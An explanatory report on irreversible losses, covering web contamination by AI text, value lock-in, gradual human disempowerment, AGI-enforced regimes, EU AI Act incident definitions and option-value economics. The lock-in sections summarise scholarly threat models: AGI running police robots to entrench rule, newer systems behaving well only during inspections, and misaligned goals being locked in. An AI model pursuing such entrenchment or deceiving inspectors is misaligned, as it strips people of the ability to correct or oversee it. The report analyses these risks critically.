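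Recording a text's origin at publication is much easier than reconstructing it later. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that AI developers share the information needed to trace machine-written text. This would do little for pages already online, unless their writers or publishers can still say how the text was produced.

### The comparison with low-background steel

People sometimes compare text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, and after the explosions that air carried traces of radioactive material into the metal. The traces made no difference to a bridge but could interfere with a sensitive radiation detector, so detector makers sought out older steel, some of it from sunken warships.

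As the comparison suggests, a date can guarantee purity when the material itself is hard to test. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2019 cannot contain ChatGPT's writing, even if a detector flags it. Both materials are also valuable mainly for particular uses. Most readers of a recipe, for example, don't care whether AI helped write it.

But steel is a poor example of permanent contamination, because the air's purity was, in this report's terms, slow to rebuild. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the last such test by any country took place in 1980. Radioactive material then settled out of the air and decayed. Cobalt-60, a contaminant in steel, loses half its radioactivity about every five years, so only about 2% remains after 30 years. New steel is now clean enough for most instruments.

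AI-written text stays on the web unless someone removes it, and its producers have not agreed to stop producing it. Even if they did stop, new human writing would only reduce the AI-written share. Suppose AI had written 10% of all pages and people wrote every page from then on. If the web grew by 10% a year, it would double in size in about seven years, and the AI-written share would fall to 5%.

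Unlike old steel, old text can be copied by any number of developers without being used up. But it goes out of date. A detector maker can use steel from 1920 as if it were new, while an archive from 2021 contains nothing about a drug that doctors began prescribing in 2025.

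## Entrenched values and institutions

Values and institutions need to change when people find something wrong with them, and some writers fear that AI will make this harder or impossible. Chatbots may repeat people's opinions back to them until everyone thinks alike. Governments and companies that rely on AI may stop needing people, who could then no longer reform these institutions. Or a ruler, a group or an AI system may use advanced AI to keep one set of values in force for thousands or even millions of years. Writers call all of these "lock-in", although they differ in the evidence for them and in the prospect of undoing them.

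### Opinions that pass through a chatbot and back

Language models learn from what people write and which answers users prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this creates a feedback loop. A model picks up its users' beliefs and presents them with an expert's authority, users come to hold those beliefs more firmly, and developers then train the next version on data from those users. Each user treats the model as an independent source, although its answers partly reflect the user's own opinion.

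In the mathematical version, *n* users and one AI model all estimate the same unknown number. Each takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round, so any of them working alone would get steadily closer to the truth. But the users and the model also take account of each other's estimates. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives each user and λ₂ the weight each user gives the model, where 1 means giving the other's estimate as much weight as one's own. If *n*λ₁λ₂ is below 1, all the estimates converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the group counts the same evidence repeatedly and becomes increasingly confident in a wrong number. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross this threshold. A larger group does not necessarily cross it, because people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows.

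Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in natural language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people with views on a question from an online debating forum and an authority they consulted. The authority's only source was a summary of what the 100 already believed. On all four questions, opinions moved towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1, finishing near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. This shows that the loop can work in principle, but the agents followed instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence. They were also copies of one model, so some of the drift may reflect that model's habits.

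The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. To measure the diversity of concepts in these conversations, they arranged the concepts into a tree of related ideas and measured how widely users' concepts were spread across it. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5.

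Stronger evidence is that the trend in diversity turned downwards after each of three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the team followed 181 heavy users individually, the main measure also showed a decline, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). All six versions of that analysis showed a decline, which was significant in two.

A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. It might refuse more questions about religion, for example, or attract more programmers. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials. People's questions to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone can stop asking about abortion without changing their mind about it.

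### Whether retraining would bring the old opinions back

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. They prove that the group stays wrong if trust changes slowly but always remains above the threshold. They did not work out what happens when trust falls below it, but their equations imply that the group recovers. Every user in the model keeps a private estimate made only from their own measurements, so if users lost all trust in the AI, they would all return to those estimates in the next round.

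If trust only falls, recovery takes longer. At *n*λ₁λ₂ = 1.1, the weight of the recycled opinions eventually grows by 10% every two rounds, and at 0.9 it shrinks by 10% every two rounds. Undoing 100 rounds of growth therefore takes about 90 rounds at 0.9 and about 950 at 0.99. The group's accuracy recovers slowly but without hysteresis, because the threshold is the same in both directions.

People do not keep a record of what they would have thought without AI. A company could restore a saved older model within a day, but its users would still hold their new opinions, and the next round of training would pass those opinions back to the model.

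Suppose users' average opinion has moved from 0.5 to 0.9, and the company brings back a model at 0.5. Each month, users move a tenth of the way towards the model. If the company stops the model from learning, users' average falls to about 0.61 after a year. If the model keeps learning and also moves a tenth of the way towards its users each month, the two meet at 0.7, and half of the shift remains.

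Neither policy would restore the original disagreement. In the Ginsburg simulation, the agents began in two opposing camps, and a model at 0.5 would draw everyone into the middle. To recover its disagreements, a society needs people who still hold the other view, or at least books by people who did. While these exist, the loss of diversity is reversible, though perhaps slowly. Fact-checking and models that learn from sources other than people also counteract the loop.

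### Losing influence and the means to regain it

Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence without a sudden takeover. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Elections and boycotts are the visible ways people control these institutions, but the paper suggests that the institutions' dependence on people may matter more. The importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has lived in a society without it.

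This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. People might stay rich while losing control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

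People who lost influence over the situation would also lose the means of correcting it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If output falls in proportion to the labour withdrawn, and labour earns 60% of national income, a strike by a quarter of all workers reduces national output by 15%. If labour's share has fallen to 6%, the same strike reduces output by 1.5%. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore a tax revolt by its citizens. Automated weapons might fire on a crowd when soldiers could have refused. People could still vote, but the politicians they elected would rely on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean.

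Repairing one harm can also cause another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would weaken one of the reasons governments have historically listened to them.

Reform therefore has a deadline, even if nobody can see it. Suppose that regaining control of an institution requires people with 20% of national income to act together, and that this requirement rises by two percentage points a year as the AI becomes harder to replace. People have 60% of national income now, but their share falls by five points a year, so it drops below the requirement in a little under six years. Reform would be difficult in year five and impossible in year seven, without any dramatic event in between.

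Kulveit and colleagues call people's eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but support this with arguments and historical parallels rather than measurements. One parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Norway shows that oil money doesn't have to end democracy, although the Norwegian state still needs its people's work and taxes. The parallel also suggests that the loss might be reversible, since a government whose oil runs out has to tax its citizens again. People would presumably regain some bargaining power if AI stopped working, but by then they might be unable to stop it themselves.

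*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a real weakness, because AI development needs chip factories, electricity and a functioning legal system, and a society whose institutions were failing its people might not keep all of these going. An interruption would make employers and governments need people again, though it would help less if most people had already forgotten how to do the work.

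Another reply is that institutions can restrain one another, as when states regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies can also influence states. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. People could also use AI to read complicated laws or monitor officials. How much this helps depends on whether ordinary people can afford systems as good as those the government uses.

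"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process it describes. It suggests tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures could show whether the deadline for preventing disempowerment was getting closer, but not when it would arrive.

### How long regimes and constitutions have lasted

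Powerful people have often tried to make their rule permanent, and so far most have failed. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that half of national constitutions since 1789 lasted no more than about 19 years. If the rate of failure were constant, a constitution would have a 3.6% chance of ending each year. The Nazi government, which promised a thousand-year empire, lasted 12 years, and the Soviet Union lasted 69.

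The US Constitution has survived since 1789, but it has changed a good deal. It originally protected slavery, which Americans abolished by amendment in 1865 after a civil war. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. A constitution's long survival is therefore weak evidence that anyone can keep a fixed set of rules in force.

The end of a regime doesn't always restore what it destroyed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I banned the Mass, which is legal again today. Both forms of Christianity survived because each had believers, priests and books elsewhere. The Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did not have this protection. Pope Innocent III began a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 people. Their religion had disappeared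 from Europe by 1350, and nobody has been able to restore it as a living tradition.

These cases may be a poor guide to AI because a government with an AI successor to its leader and AI guards on its border might avoid several of the ways in which past regimes ended. Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards approved a democratic constitution three years later. In November 1989, an East German border officer facing a large crowd opened a crossing in Berlin without orders. Other rulers lost wars, ran out of money or found that their armies would no longer obey.

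### The case for values that last millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes in detail how this could happen. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

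A power that dominated the world could use AGI to try to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, put the AGI in charge of police and military robots, and store copies of it in several places. Whenever newer AI systems took over some of the work, the power could reload the original AGI to check them. This arrangement would last only if the copies preserved the original goals, the checks caught errors, power never passed to successors who thought differently, and no challenger became strong enough to overthrow the system.

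Exact copying is the strongest part of the argument. The people who interpret a written constitution change over time, but an AGI interpreter could be preserved as a computer file. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. But in 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed over whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. A single AGI might be more consistent than two politicians, but it would still have to apply old rules to questions its makers never considered, so the regime would be preserving a way of reaching answers without knowing what all the answers would be.

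The original goals may also be wrong. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, and copying would preserve any mistakes. Imperfect alignment could therefore lock in values that nobody chose, even for a million years. It could also prevent lock-in by making the system unstable. For example, an AGI might enforce the constitution for fifty years and then meet a situation in which it behaves quite differently.

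Error correction works extremely well for files. Suppose a regime keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in any year, and every year it replaces any copy that differs from the majority. This fails only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, which happens about once in 100,000 years. With seven copies, a majority is corrupted about once in 3 million years. A fault that affects every copy at once, such as a flaw in the software that compares them, would make failure much more likely.

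Checking newer systems is harder than checking files, because the original AGI may have to judge systems far more capable than itself. A more capable system might learn to behave well only during inspections. The regime could ban systems too advanced for the original AGI to understand, but a rival without such a ban might then overtake the regime.

Many rulers whom no one could remove lost power only when they died. Digital rulers would not age, and medicine might let human rulers live much longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might not be stable, because the copies might not trust one another. Stalin's purge of 1936 to 1938 killed about a million people, including many of his colleagues. A ruler who never dies may also change his values. MacAskill replies that people may become able to edit their own minds, so a zealot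 could remove any possibility of doubt. Parents and governments might likewise choose the beliefs of the next generation.

Outside challengers are harder to rule out. One world government would have no rivals, and several powers could also reach a lasting balance if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill accepts that past defences, such as castles and trenches, gave only a temporary advantage because somebody invented a way round them. He thinks such inventions could stop at technological maturity, a hypothetical point at which people have made essentially every discovery they ever will. Advanced AI would also help a regime predict disasters, and settlements around other stars could survive the loss of Earth. But nobody knows whether technological maturity is possible or how long it would take to reach, and until then any regime could fall to a technology it didn't foresee.

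### How short-term power might become permanent

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime must keep its yearly chance of ending to about 7 in 10 million. The yearly chance for a typical national constitution is roughly 50,000 times higher. MacAskill argues that rulers could reach the lower figure gradually, using ten secure years to prepare for twenty more, and those twenty to prepare for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

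Whether the argument for permanent rule works depends on how fast the regime's risk of falling declines. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, starting with ten years, and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, it has a 35% chance of still being in power. After twenty, or about 10 million years, the chance is 12%, and it keeps declining towards zero. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling. The argument therefore works only if the risk per period keeps shrinking, even as the periods get longer.

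MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen, but thinks it is reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, that lock-in was among the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but the argument remains untested because no one has built an institution of this kind. The paper's claims about politics and future technology are much more speculative than its claims about storing information, which are based on established engineering.

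### Reversible by whom

A radiologist who loses a skill usually wants it back, but a person whose values have changed may not want to return to the old ones and may even be glad to have lost them. For example, someone who adopted a new opinion after months of talking to a chatbot would probably say they had learned something.

Suppose a ruler uses AGI to enforce a state religion. This is easily reversible for the ruler, who could end it tomorrow with a signature. It is irreversible for a dissident, who could not end it with any amount of money or effort, and costly to reverse for a neighbouring country, which might be able to end it but only by winning a war. The ruler's great-grandchildren might also have the power to end it, but they almost certainly won't want to, because their parents chose their beliefs before they were born.

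MacAskill avoids defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because his central cases include rulers who could change course but will not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it by uncertainty, so that a feature of the world is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. This definition is useful for forecasting, but it differs from irreversibility, because an outcome can be almost certain to last even though someone could easily change it.

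We can avoid some of the confusion by asking what people are able to do, such as whether someone who came to disagree with the state religion could say so, find others who agree, and change the law or move away. If people could once do these things and no longer can, they have lost the ability to revise their society's values, which is a loss even if everyone alive is content. For the great-grandchildren, we also have to ask whether they can seriously consider the alternatives, since a legal right to object means little to people whose parents designed them never to use it.

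### Good values that last

Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, and the ban has lasted partly because the arguments for it are so much better than the arguments against it. People are still free to hear both. The ban's persistence is not a harm, because a harm requires the loss of something valuable, and a society loses nothing valuable when it stops enslaving people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise use "lock-in" without implying that the locked-in path is bad.

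People who entrench their values nearly always believe those values are improvements. If English lawmakers in 1560 had been able to fix their religious laws permanently, attending Mass would still be a crime in England. MacAskill notes that leaving values open can also look reckless, because a fascist government might come to power later. One compromise is to entrench only a few protections, such as a ban on slavery and the right to criticise the government, and leave the rest to later generations. But he warns that even a minimal set of moral rules could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in.

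Values could also become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, well-meaning parents who choose their children's values could end it.

### What would make the loss irreversible

If chatbots made opinions more alike, that alone would not be an irreversible loss, because other views can spread again while some people still hold them or others can read about them. A tradition is irreversibly lost when its last followers die and too little evidence remains to revive it, as happened with the Cathars. Such a loss is most likely in small communities that pass on their beliefs mainly by word of mouth.

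Institutions that no longer need people are costly to reform, but reform remains possible while citizens can act together. Citizens' loss of influence becomes irreversible if AI can run the economy and the security forces without them, they cannot shut it down, and no outside power or breakdown does so for them. All three conditions would have to hold throughout the stated period. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think society could move in this direction, but they do not show that it would reach this point.

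An AGI-run regime that fixed values in place would be the clearest case of true irreversibility, because it would be designed to defeat every attempt at change. Such a regime would need a system whose goals stay stable, reliable checks on its successors, and enough power to resist rebels, rivals and disasters. The loss would be irreversible for the people excluded from power, but not for a ruler who could still order the system to stop. If the ruler gave up that ability, the loss would be irreversible for everyone. Even a regime that lasted a million years would be irreversible only in the relative sense, since it might end later.

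The loss becomes irreversible for individuals after a much shorter period. Many of Franco's opponents died before he did in 1975, and nothing they could have done would have given them a free Spain in their lifetimes.

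## How laws use the word irreversible

Lawmakers have used the word "irreversible" for decades to decide when someone must take precautions, study the effects of a project or report an accident. Its effect depends on the words next to it. A disaster that causes serious but temporary harm would trigger a rule that covers "serious or irreversible" harm, but not one that covers "serious and irreversible" harm.

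### "Serious or irreversible" in the Rio Declaration

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. An oil spill that would clear naturally in ten years qualifies because it is serious. The word "irreversible" therefore changes the result only for damage that is permanent but not serious, such as the loss of one unremarkable rock formation. Governments need not spend much to save the rock, because the measures must be cost-effective.

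The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the meaning of "serious or irreversible damage" among the questions that Principle 15 raises. Other lawmakers adopted nearly the same words anyway. Sunstein quotes them from the UN climate convention and from a San Francisco ordinance, which covers damage to people as well as to nature. He builds his own precautionary principle for irreversible harm on such texts.

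About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists left out the word "irreversible" when they wrote their own version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Without the words "serious or irreversible", the principle could apply even to a threat of minor, temporary harm.

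### Commitments of resources in US law

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 applies "irreversible" to the resources a project uses up. Before a major project, a federal agency must describe the project's environmental effects, including "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Congress narrowed this phrase to federal resources in 2023.

"Irreversible" and "irretrievable" can mean different things. The US Forest Service commonly calls a loss irreversible if it is permanent or nearly so, as when a company mines out a seam of coal. It calls a loss irretrievable if the land produces nothing for a while. If a ski resort occupies part of a forest for 30 years, nobody can recover the timber that would have grown there, but trees can grow again once the resort closes.

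The agency has to discuss these commitments but may still make them. The timing matters more, as courts insist that agencies study a project's effects before making irretrievable commitments to it, Sunstein notes. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled against officials who had signed an agreement to support the Makah Tribe's plan to hunt whales before studying its effects. No whale had died under the plan when they signed, and in principle they could have changed their minds. But the court was concerned that they were unlikely to assess the plan with an open mind after promising to support it.

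### "Serious and irreversible" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
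- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only a disruption to infrastructure has to be irreversible to count as a serious incident. A provider must report such a disruption within two days of learning about it, compared with ten days for a death and normally fifteen for other serious incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses the words "serious" and "irreversible" to separate two levels of harm. It defines any disruption of critical infrastructure by AI as an "AI incident", and a serious and irreversible disruption as a "serious AI incident". The EU AI Act requires reporting only for the upper level.

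EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that they left this definition unchanged. But they postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include electricity supply, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Until December 2027, the duty to report probably does not apply to any grid systems.

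According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Act will not cover infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### "Easily corrigible or reversible"

Article 7 uses a weaker test for a different purpose. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add uses to Annex III if they pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical solutions available.

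How easily an outcome can be reversed is a matter of degree, but the same clause bars the Commission from treating an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank's software refused someone a loan because of their ethnicity, for example, the bank could correct the decision in an afternoon, but the Commission would still have to count it as not easily reversible.

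Lawmakers may have wanted to stop companies from excusing a harm by promising to fix it later. As written, the criterion does little to distinguish one use from another, because the Commission can add a use only if it already threatens health, safety or rights. It also groups irreversible losses with many that are only costly to reverse, since neither kind is easy to undo.

### What the Commission treats as irreversible

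The EU AI Act does not define "irreversible". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists five factors for deciding whether a disruption of infrastructure counts as irreversible. Only one clearly describes an irreversible loss: the loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct.

Three of the others are costly to reverse, but in each case people could eventually get the service back. One is damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or that destroys specialised equipment "not readily available". Another is the "permanent disablement" of a critical site, such as a rail junction or power substation, that would take years to repair or replace. The third is the loss of a satellite that would typically take years to replace.

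The remaining item is contamination of water, soil or air, with no duration specified. A river may be clean again within a week of a spill, while heavy metals can stay in soil for centuries.

The Commission had a practical reason to read the word broadly. Engineers can eventually rebuild almost any substation, so on a strict reading hardly any physical damage to a power grid would count as irreversible. But the Commission's examples leave a large gap between a part that is out of stock and a wait of several years, so it is unclear how to treat a three-month outage. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can finally decide what the word means.

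### A power failure repaired in three weeks

Suppose that in 2028 a European grid operator uses a new AI system to disconnect overloaded lines. The system sends wrong commands and damages the grid's controls. For three weeks, 300,000 people have power for only part of each day, until engineers repair the controls with parts they had in stock. Nobody dies, and the failure does no lasting damage.

The Rio Declaration would not apply, because it concerns the environment. If a government adopted the same wording for infrastructure, the risk of such a failure would qualify as serious, even though the damage is reversible. The government could not delay a cost-effective backup system merely because experts were unsure how likely a failure was. This duty would arise before the failure, and the failure would not create a new one.

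Under the US Act, the power cut would not be a commitment of resources, so it would trigger no duty either. A federal agency planning a new power line would have to discuss the resources the line would use up, whether or not the line's controls later failed.

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. The failure is serious, because the European Commission counts disruption of social and economic activities as serious. But a repair with parts already in stock matches none of the Commission's examples of irreversibility, so the failure is not a serious incident on this ground.

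The answer could change if the wrong commands had also destroyed a large transformer that takes two years to replace, even if engineers still restored everyone's supply in three weeks by sending power along other lines. The grid would have lost specialised equipment that was not readily available, which the draft treats as a sign of irreversibility. But the Act refers to a disruption of "management or operation", and that disruption would have ended after three weeks. The draft does not say whether irreversibility depends on the equipment or the service.

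The provider would also have to decide whether to report before it knew how long the repair would take. Under the draft, a provider that is still unsure whether an incident is irreversible should submit an initial report within two days. So the provider might have to report the three-week failure after all, and explain later that it was reversible.

Another provision may remove this duty. Under Article 73(9), providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The Commission's draft applies this limit to electricity, water, gas, heating and road traffic, because two other EU laws already require reports in those sectors. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the same interpretation. On that reading, the "serious and irreversible" test would rarely matter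 for the infrastructure most people would think of first.

This reading is open to dispute because Article 73(9) exempts providers who are subject to the other rules, and a software company that sells a tool to a grid operator may not be. Elsewhere in the same draft, the European Commission says that a disruption reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if AI caused it and it is irreversible. That advice has little use if providers in these sectors report only breaches of rights.

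The grid operator would have to report the failure whether or not the disruption was reversible. NIS2 requires a warning within 24 hours of any incident that causes severe operational disruption, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. The AI Act would add a duty if, for example, the system had systematically cut off poorer districts first, because that could breach the right to equal treatment.

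AI safety components in electricity supply are already on the list, so Article 7 would not change the outcome for this operator. If they were not listed, the Commission could not treat a power cut that endangered people's health as easily reversible, even if engineers repaired the grid quickly.

### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

Some writers want irreversibility to decide much more than who files a report. Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, argues that existing rules work well for harms that authorities can largely repair afterwards, and proposes a threshold, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline, beyond which they should also require safeguards in advance. A harm crosses it if it meets three conditions:

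- *Non-restorability*: no intervention can return the affected system to a state that works as well as before.
- *Relational depth*: the harm changes whom people trust or believe across many decisions.
- *Distributional diffusion*: the harm spreads faster than a central authority can contain or correct it.

Duseja intends this treatment for large-scale AI-generated misinformation and defamation. The safeguards include human oversight that leaves a record, features that slow users down before they accept or share a claim, and a way to trace where content came from. Irreversible but local harms would fall under strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage without proof of fault. Job losses caused by AI working as its makers intended would be a matter for economic policy.

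Only non-restorability concerns whether people can undo the harm. Relational depth describes the kind of harm, and diffusion compares how fast the harm spreads with how fast the correction does. Suppose a false story reaches a million people in a day, while a correction reaches 100,000 of them a day. The story spreads much faster than the correction, but if the correction works, everyone will have dropped the false belief after ten days. If it doesn't work, the harm may last, but for a reason unrelated to how fast the story spread.

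The Baseline therefore relies on its first condition alone to separate irreversible harms from costly ones. Duseja calls a harm "effectively irreversible" if restoring an equivalent function is not feasible within "governance-relevant time horizons". This definition is based on function and includes a time limit, but doesn't specify how long that limit is. If public trust in a news service would take eight years to recover, the loss is irreversible if the limit is a four-year parliamentary term, but only slow to reverse if it is a decade.

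The condition also allows for hysteresis, in which a system that has passed a tipping point can return to its earlier state, but only after a strong enough intervention. The proposal compares irreversible harm to crossing a tipping point, after which a system settles into a new state and intervention can only limit further damage. Under that comparison, an official who gave the hypothetical hospital four trainers when it needed six would wrongly conclude that nothing could restore its training programme.

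Using spread to choose the remedy can also assign a poor remedy to harms that are local but irreversible. If a company's AI system deletes the only recordings of a language with twelve speakers, the loss would fall under strict liability because it is local, but no payment could bring the recordings back. The prospect of paying might make the company more careful, but probably not by much if a court would put a low price on the recordings. Requiring a safeguard in advance, such as a backup, would be cheap and would prevent the loss.

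### What a legal test would need to specify

A workable legal test would need to include the details that any claim of irreversibility has to specify. For power supply, a disruption might count as irreversible if the operator could not restore normal service to the affected customers within five years, using any staff and equipment it could reasonably obtain. The three-week failure would not qualify, and neither would the loss of a transformer that takes two years to replace. For records, the test would have to depend on whether anyone could recover the contents, since a new, empty registry would not help someone prove their citizenship.

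If the law sets a fixed period, everyone knows in advance where the limit is. The period is somewhat arbitrary, and an operator might lower its estimate to stay just below it, but the phrase "not readily available" is at least as easy to manipulate.

Lawmakers who also want to cover long disruptions can name them separately. The EU's Environmental Crime Directive refers to "irreversible or long-lasting" damage and lists duration and reversibility as separate factors in judging how serious the damage is. If the AI Act used similar wording, the European Commission could cover a two-year wait for an electrical transformer without calling it irreversible.

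The test would also need a rule for the period before anyone knows whether the harm can be reversed. The draft's requirement for an initial report is sensible, because a report takes little work and the provider can correct it later. An order to shut down a system that thousands of people rely on would need stronger evidence, a date for reviewing the order, and a decision about who must show that the damage can be undone.

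Some rules would work better without the word "irreversible". The European Commission describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system. If twenty grid operators use the same faulty software and it fails at one of them, the other nineteen need to know quickly, even if engineers can repair the failure in three weeks.

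## How each kind of loss changes the case for precaution

Reporting a failure takes a grid operator a few hours, so a law can require it before anyone knows whether the damage is permanent. Most precautions are more burdensome. A hospital that delays buying an AI tool may miss tumours the tool would have found, and one that keeps its old system running alongside the new one has to pay for both. How much precaution is justified depends partly on how hard the harm would be to undo, and economists have a fairly exact way of calculating this.

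### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974) brought option value into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered land that people can develop now or later but cannot return to its wild state, when better information about the consequences will come later.

The hypothetical hospital faces the same kind of choice in deciding whether to delete its original scans. Deleting them now saves $20,000 in the first year. After that year, the hospital will know whether its doctors need the originals. If they don't (an 80% chance), deletion saves another $100,000 in later years. If they do (a 20% chance), having deleted the scans costs $300,000.

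If the hospital ignores the coming information, it compares averages. Deleting now is worth $20,000 + $80,000 − $60,000 = $40,000, and deleting in a year is worth $20,000, so it deletes now. But if it waits, it can keep the scans if they turn out to be useful and delete them if they don't. That plan is worth 80% of $100,000, or $80,000. Being able to decide after learning raises the value of waiting from $20,000 to $80,000, and the $60,000 difference is the option value.

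Option value does not rule out irreversible acts. If deleting the scans saved $70,000 in the first year, the hospital should delete them immediately. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and the decision-maker then weighs benefits against costs as usual.

Option value also exists when a loss is costly to reverse but not irreversible, and such a loss calls for some precaution, in proportion to the cost of reversing it. Suppose another hospital keeps copies of the scans and would sell them for $50,000. Deleting now then carries a 20% chance of having to pay $50,000, so the option value is $10,000. The first-year saving of $20,000 is larger, so deletion is justified. If the copies cost $200,000, the option value is $40,000, and the hospital should wait.

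In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should secure an "option" to prevent it later, which may mean spending money, delaying a project or making it smaller. Investors buy similar options when they pay for the right to abandon a venture or scale it back, and a hospital does so when it pays extra for an AI contract it can cancel.

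### When a sector cannot switch back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the idea to AI. In the paper's model, every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, after which using it does more harm than good. Switching back would then be better, but each sector that has adopted the new technology has a probability η of being stuck with it. The paper's example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

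Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη[*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage it does after a disaster. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is its yearly arrival rate if one is coming, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain from adopting the new technology, and the right side is the expected loss from being unable to abandon it.

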